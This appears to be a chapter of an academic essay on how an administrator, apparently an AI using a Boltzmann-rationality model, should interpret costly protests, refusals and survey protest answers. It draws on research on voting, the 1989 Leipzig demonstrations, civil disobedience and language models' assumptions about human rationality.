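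### How rational language models take people to be

Many AI systems that might advise or govern would be built on language models, which nobody programs with an explicit value of β. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested what five such models assume about people by having the models predict which of two gambles people would choose. For 9,831 problems from an existing dataset, each answered by at least 15 people, they compared the predictions with the choices people made and with the choices that maximise expected winnings.

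When the models reasoned step by step, they greatly overestimated how often people maximise their winnings. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choices that maximise winnings, compared with only 0.48 for people's own choices. The correlation between its predictions and people's choices was 0.61. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o predicted less rational choices than it had for people, and these predictions came closer to the human choices.

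A second experiment tested how models infer preferences from choices. The models compared pairs of choices that somebody had made among bundles of sweets, and judged which was better evidence that the person liked a particular sweet. The researchers used these judgments to rank 47 choices by strength of evidence. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with that of human participants, who had also reasoned as though the chooser were rational. The correlation fell to 0.87 when the bundles contained electric shocks instead of sweets. Protests are probably more like the shocks, because the protester accepts something unpleasant.

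These results count against a low β. Suppose an administrator assumes β = 5 and still considers only gains of 0 and 1. One protest at a cost of 4 then has a likelihood ratio of 148, which raises the administrator's belief that the resident objects from 1% to 60%. But under this model, even a resident with a gain of 1 would protest on only about three days in ten million. The administrator should conclude that its list of gains is wrong. If it lowers β instead, it will end up treating the protest as noise, even though it started by assuming that people are highly rational.

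The study gives less reason to reject the Boltzmann model itself. In the experiment with sweets and shocks, the rational model was the Boltzmann formula with β left at 1, so language models' predictions could match it without implying that people never err. The predictions about gambles were also much noisier without step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-4-Turbo's sometimes seemed not to depend on the probabilities at all. Liu and colleagues warn that results from controlled, abstract tasks may not hold in ordinary life. They tested models available in 2024, and none of the tasks involved politics.

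### Whether people value taking part

Voting raises the same puzzle as protest. One vote almost never decides an election, so the expected benefit seems too small to justify the walk to the polling station. In 1968 the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook answered this with a formula for the reward from voting:

R = pB − C + D

Here p is the chance that the vote decides the result, B is the benefit if the voter's side wins, and C is the cost of voting. D is the value of taking part, such as the satisfaction of doing one's duty. For a protester, D might be self-respect, or solidarity with disabled neighbours. If D is greater than 4, protesting is the better option even for someone who expects to achieve nothing.

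The objection to D is that it can explain too much. An analyst who sees a person vote can always choose a D large enough to make voting worthwhile, just as Armstrong and Mindermann could explain any behaviour by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever the person does. D explains an act only if we can measure D separately from the act. Riker and Ordeshook tried to do this with survey questions about civic duty, and found that people with a stronger sense of duty voted more often. An administrator could ask residents about their sense of obligation to their neighbours before changing the bus service, then see whether the answers predicted who protested.

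In *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997), the political scientist Susanne Lohmann doubts that we need the psychological benefits, norms and leaders that scholars have invoked to explain why people protest. She gives an example with ten people, at least three of whom must revolt to overthrow a regime. Success is worth 1 to each of them, and each has a private cost of taking part between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, everybody whose cost is below 0.28 joins in. Each person then has a 28% chance of joining and the same chance of making the difference between success and failure, so self-interest is enough to explain why people join. In another equilibrium, nobody joins.

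When thousands of people protest, each is much less likely to change the outcome, and Lohmann accepts that huge turnouts are the real challenge for her approach. Concern for others could explain some of this turnout even if people don't value taking part for its own sake. Suppose 10,000 disabled residents each lose 50 units when free travel ends, and one more protester has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reversing the decision. A resident who cares about those losses as much as their own can expect to do 5 units of good by protesting, while giving up 4. The administrator missed this reason to protest because it counted only what protesters gain for themselves.

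Adding D can make a protest stronger or weaker evidence of objection, depending on who feels the benefit of taking part. Suppose that benefit is worth 3 and β is 1. If only residents who object to the cut feel it, the ratio for one protest rises from 49 to 55. If everyone feels it, residents with no objection protest 27% of the time and the ratio falls to 3.7. The administrator therefore has to ask whether people value this particular cause or would turn out for any protest.

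The assumption of a low β is easier to check. If β were 0.1, crowds of residents with no interest in free travel would protest every day, and the administrator can see that the streets are empty. If the administrator fixes β at 1 and allows for concern worth 6, a costlier protest is stronger evidence of concern. If it estimates β from the protests, a higher cost can instead weaken that evidence, and it may need to see the same people return before it takes them seriously.

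### Why cost can make dissent informative

Some political scientists treat protest as credible because it is costly. In *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, Lohmann (1993) describes individuals who hold private information relevant to a policy, such as how it has affected them. Some of them take costly action even though they could leave it to others, and a political leader learns from how many do. The leader learns only part of what people know, because some extremists act regardless of their private information in order to manipulate the decision, and other people stay at home and keep their information to themselves.

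In a signalling model, people protest partly because they expect a response, so an administrator that ignores protests changes how many it sees. A Boltzmann observer that treats the protester's utilities as fixed does not account for this. Suppose protesting is worth 6 to a resident, 4 for the hope of changing the policy and 2 for speaking out. At a cost of 4 and β = 1, the resident protests on 88% of days. Once it is clear that the administrator pays no attention, protesting is worth only 2, and the resident protests on 12% of days. The administrator could mistake this drop for consent. The remaining protests are also weaker evidence, because a protest is 6.6 times as likely from this resident as from one who gets nothing from protesting, down from 49 times.

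Lohmann, in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, applied the theory to 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany, between 1989 and 1991. The regime had crushed a revolt of 500,000 people in 1953, and mass demonstrations were unheard of for the next 36 years. An observer using a Boltzmann model with a grievance of 6, a cost of 8 and β = 1, and treating each of the roughly 1,900 quiet Mondays as an independent choice, would have put the odds against a grievance at more than 10¹⁰⁰ to 1. In the autumn of 1989, people in Leipzig demonstrated on thirteen Mondays in a row. More than 300,000 turned out on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later.

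On Lohmann's account, the demonstrations made public what many people had known privately about the regime, which then lost its hold on power. The demonstrations gradually died out as there was less left to reveal. This fits the rise and fall of the protests, but other accounts may fit too. In *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, Karl-Dieter Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern explain the protests by the motives of individual citizens, many of whom believed their own participation would make a difference. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,300 Leipzig residents in late 1990, along with 209 members of opposition groups.

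Lohmann objects that by then everybody knew the revolution had succeeded, so people may have remembered feeling more influential than they had at the time. She also trusts costly acts more than survey answers, because a respondent loses nothing by answering carelessly. The cost of marching is a good reason to believe that the marchers cared about something, but an observer still needs their slogans, their conversations or a survey to learn what it was.

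Protesting is also harder for some people than for others. In *Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest*, Gause (2020) argues that legislators can learn more from poor protesters than from rich ones, because people with few resources protest only about what matters most to them. She compared roll-call votes in the US Congress between 1991 and 1996 with protests about civil rights, minority issues and civil liberties reported in the New York Times. Legislators were more likely to support the preferences of protesters than those of non-protesters. They were also more likely to support protesters from racial and ethnic minorities, low-income groups and grassroots groups than protesters with more resources. In her book, *The Advantage of Disadvantage*, she reports that a legislator's party, race or electoral vulnerability changed the size of this effect but seldom its direction.

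If β is fixed, the Boltzmann model also treats a costlier protest as stronger evidence of a grievance. Suppose protesting costs a salaried resident 2 and a resident paid by the hour 4. At β = 1, the salaried resident is 8.2 times as likely to protest with a grievance of 6 as with none. For the hourly resident the ratio is 49, about six times as high. If the administrator thinks β could equally well be 0.1 or 1, the ratios fall to 2.8 and 3.4, so the hourly resident's protest is only slightly stronger evidence than the salaried resident's.

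Gause's evidence doesn't prove that legislators reason this way. The New York Times reports only some protests, and those large or dramatic enough to be covered may differ from the rest. Legislators might also have been responding to whatever provoked the protest, or to letters and phone calls from the same constituents. Her results do show that elected politicians didn't treat costly protest by disadvantaged people as noise.

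*Loud and Clear* (2017) argues that protests with a focused message are more likely to affect policy than unfocused ones. This makes sense in terms of likelihood ratios, because if half the marchers want free travel restored and the other half want the bus company privatised, the size of the crowd is weak evidence for either demand, however much the marchers gave up to be there.

Protesters may not need to convey much information. Rasmusen (1993) suggests that a costly protest can work by drawing a politician's attention, leading the politician to study the issue independently and change position. Suppose an inquiry into the bus service costs 20 and would prevent a loss of 1,000 if residents have a serious objection. If the administrator thinks the chance of a serious objection is 1%, the expected saving is 10, and the inquiry isn't worthwhile. If a protest raises that estimate to 2.6%, the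 expected saving is 26, so the administrator should investigate even while thinking the protest was probably a mistake.

### Accepting punishment as a sign of sincerity

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. People who commit it act openly and accept the legal consequences, which Rawls thought helps convince the majority that they are sincere and still respect the law in general.

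We can express this argument in the Boltzmann model. Suppose some residents refuse to pay their own fares until free travel returns, and an observer wants to distinguish these objectors from opportunists who just want a free ride. Anyone can pay, dodge the fare secretly at an expected cost of 1, or refuse openly and accept a penalty of 4. A free ride is worth 2 to everybody, and an open refusal is worth 6 to an objector, including the ride.

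| What the resident does | Utility to an opportunist | Utility to an objector | Probability for an opportunist | Probability for an objector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | 0 | 0 | 26% | 9% |
| Dodges the fare secretly | 1 | 1 | 71% | 24% |
| Refuses openly and accepts the penalty | −2 | 2 | 4% | 67% |

At β = 1, open refusal favours an objector over an opportunist by 19 to 1, and secret fare-dodging favours an opportunist by 2.9 to 1. Accepting the penalty is informative because the person could have broken the same rule secretly, with less risk of being penalised. If everyone who refused to pay were certain to be caught, the observer could learn nothing from whether people hid.

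The objectors in this example still dodge secretly about a quarter of the time. A resident who has children to look after, or whom the police are likely to treat badly, may have good reason to avoid arrest, so evading punishment doesn't prove insincerity. Sincere people can also be wrong about justice. Rawls treated civil disobedience as an appeal to the majority's sense of justice, and the majority has to judge the protesters' reasons as well as their willingness to suffer.

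### Survey answers that analysts discard

Researchers already routinely discard one kind of dissent. Environmental economists often ask people how much they would pay for something that has no market price, such as a cleaner river. Some respondents answer zero because they reject the question, for example because they think the polluter should pay. Economists call these answers protest responses. They usually ask people why they answered zero, then delete those who gave protest responses from the sample.

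How the analyst treats protest answers affects the result. Suppose 600 of 1,000 respondents would pay an average of £40, another 200 put no value on the river, and the remaining 200 answer zero in protest. If the analyst counts the protests as real zeros, the average is £24. Deleting them raises it to £30, which amounts to assuming that the protesters value the river as much as the other respondents do on average. But if the protesters value the river as much as the people who agreed to pay, the true average is £32, and if the river is worth only £10 to them, the true average is £26.

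The argument for deleting protest zeros is that they don't measure what the survey set out to measure. A respondent who says that the polluter should pay may care about the river more than anyone, so the answer shouldn't be recorded as indifference. But protesters may differ from other respondents. Meyerhoff, Mørkbak and Olsen (2014), in *A Meta-study Investigating the Sources of Protest Behaviour in Stated Preference Surveys*, warn that removing them can bias the sample if protests depend on who the respondents are or how the survey is designed. Removing them also makes estimates from different surveys hard to compare. The line between protesters and other respondents is also unclear, because some people who agree to pay share the protesters' objections.

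Survey design affects how many people protest. Meyerhoff and Liebe (2010), in *Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation*, analysed 254 samples from 157 studies and found more protesters in surveys with a proposed entrance fee, but many of the other survey characteristics they examined made no significant difference. They also found that most of the studies did not adequately report how the analysts identified and handled protest responses, so readers may be unable to tell how much dissent the analysts removed.

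Unlike the administrator, survey analysts delete protest responses because of the reasons respondents give, not because the answers are improbable. They may know that the respondents meant what they said. Still, the effect can be similar if the analysts keep only the final average, since the city would learn what the river is worth to people who accepted the question but not that one respondent in five objected to paying at all. The analysts could avoid this by publishing the number of protesters and their reasons beside the average.

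### Who sets the cost of dissent

A government can change the cost of protest through fines, policing and surveillance. If β is fixed at 1, a high cost makes each protest stronger evidence, but it also makes protests so rare that an observer learns less overall.

Suppose the administrator watches a single resident whose grievance is worth 6, and initially assigns a 1% probability to that grievance. The table shows how long, on average, the evidence would take to offset this prior if the resident made a new choice each day.

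| Cost of a protest | Likelihood ratio for one protest | Days with a protest | Average time to offset the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 99.8% | 7 days |
| 4 | 49 | 88% | Less than 2 days |
| 8 | 355 | 12% | 8 days |
| 12 | 402 | 0.25% | About a year |
| 16 | 403 | 0.005% | About 55 years |

Inference works best in this model when protesting has a moderate cost, because people with no grievance also join protests that cost nothing. But an administrator that raises the penalty from 4 to 16 can remain unaware of a grievance for 50 years, even while interpreting every act correctly.

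A government can also make disobedience impossible. If the city fits gates that open only for a valid ticket, nobody can refuse to pay. Every resident who travels then complies with probability 1, so their compliance is no longer evidence of what they think of the policy. Seth Lazar discusses this kind of pre-emptive control in *Lecture I* (2024), along with algorithmic enforcement that would catch nearly every breach. He argues that both encourage the illusion that we could find the right rules, build a system to apply them and then forget about governing. In his view, people must be able to contest and resist the rules themselves, for moral progress and because they are free and equal members of the community.

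Surveillance makes protest riskier for some people than for others. In *Can an algorithmic system produce dissent?*, Amrute describes how police in India arrested activists who had helped write a social media guide in support of protesting farmers. The activists had edited a shared online document, which let others trace their contributions and internet addresses. She argues that such risks depend on people's social position and where they live, and that surveillance affects minorities most severely.

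An administrator that overlooks differences in the cost of protest will misread the people who face the greatest danger. Suppose protesting costs most residents 4 but costs members of one minority 8, and the administrator assumes that it costs everybody 4. It expects an aggrieved resident to protest on 88% of days, but aggrieved members of the minority protest on only 12%. The evidence from days of protest and days of compliance would cancel out at a protest rate of 35%. Because the minority's rate is lower, the administrator becomes more certain every week that they have no objection.

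Even with an accurate estimate of the burden of protesting, it may be unfair to make people bear it before anyone listens. In *The Democratic Value of Costly Protest*, Gause (2022) asks whether a democracy can keep requiring such demanding and unequal participation. Her findings make the question harder, because the legislators she studied favoured disadvantaged groups when those groups protested, and perhaps only then. A city could make it easier to speak up by holding a secret ballot or protecting people who complain. It would learn less from any one act, but it would hear from residents who can't risk arrest.

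### Reasons to discount some protests

An administrator shouldn't treat every protest as proof of a grievance, because some protesters are mistaken about the facts. If a false rumour spreads that the city plans to close the whole bus service, people may sincerely protest against the closure. Their protest is good evidence that they would oppose closure, but it doesn't show whether they want free travel. The administrator can correct the rumour and see who still protests.

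Some people would protest whatever the policy. If 150 of 200 marchers are activists who march against every decision the city makes, their presence is no evidence about this one, and the administrator should base its conclusions on the other 50. *Information Aggregation through Costly Political Action* (Lohmann, 1994) shows that protests before a vote may help voters avoid mistakes, but may also do harm by adding noise to a vote that would otherwise have combined people's information fairly well.

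A protest may also be the work of a few organisers. Evidence from Leipzig shows that this can be hard to establish, even afterwards. Opp, Voss and Gern found that no group had organised the large gathering of 9 October 1989. According to Dale's *East Germany 1989*, they concluded that opposition groups were marginal to events and did little to get others to protest. Dale's own impression had been that members of the opposition were considerably more likely than others to attend, but he saw no reason to doubt the accuracy of the research.

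Organisers affect how strongly a protest indicates grievance if they change what a protester gains or loses by coming, but coordination alone is no reason to dismiss a protest. Suppose a political party pays each marcher the equivalent of 3 units, which reduces the net cost from 4 to 1. At β = 1, a resident with no grievance then has a 27% chance of marching, and the ratio falls from 49 to 3.7. The administrator can discount the march heavily without assuming that any marcher made a mistake or chose unreliably.

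This kind of discount depends on facts that others can check, such as who paid and how much. If city employees receive full pay while attending a rally in support of the cuts, the administrator must discount that rally in the same way.
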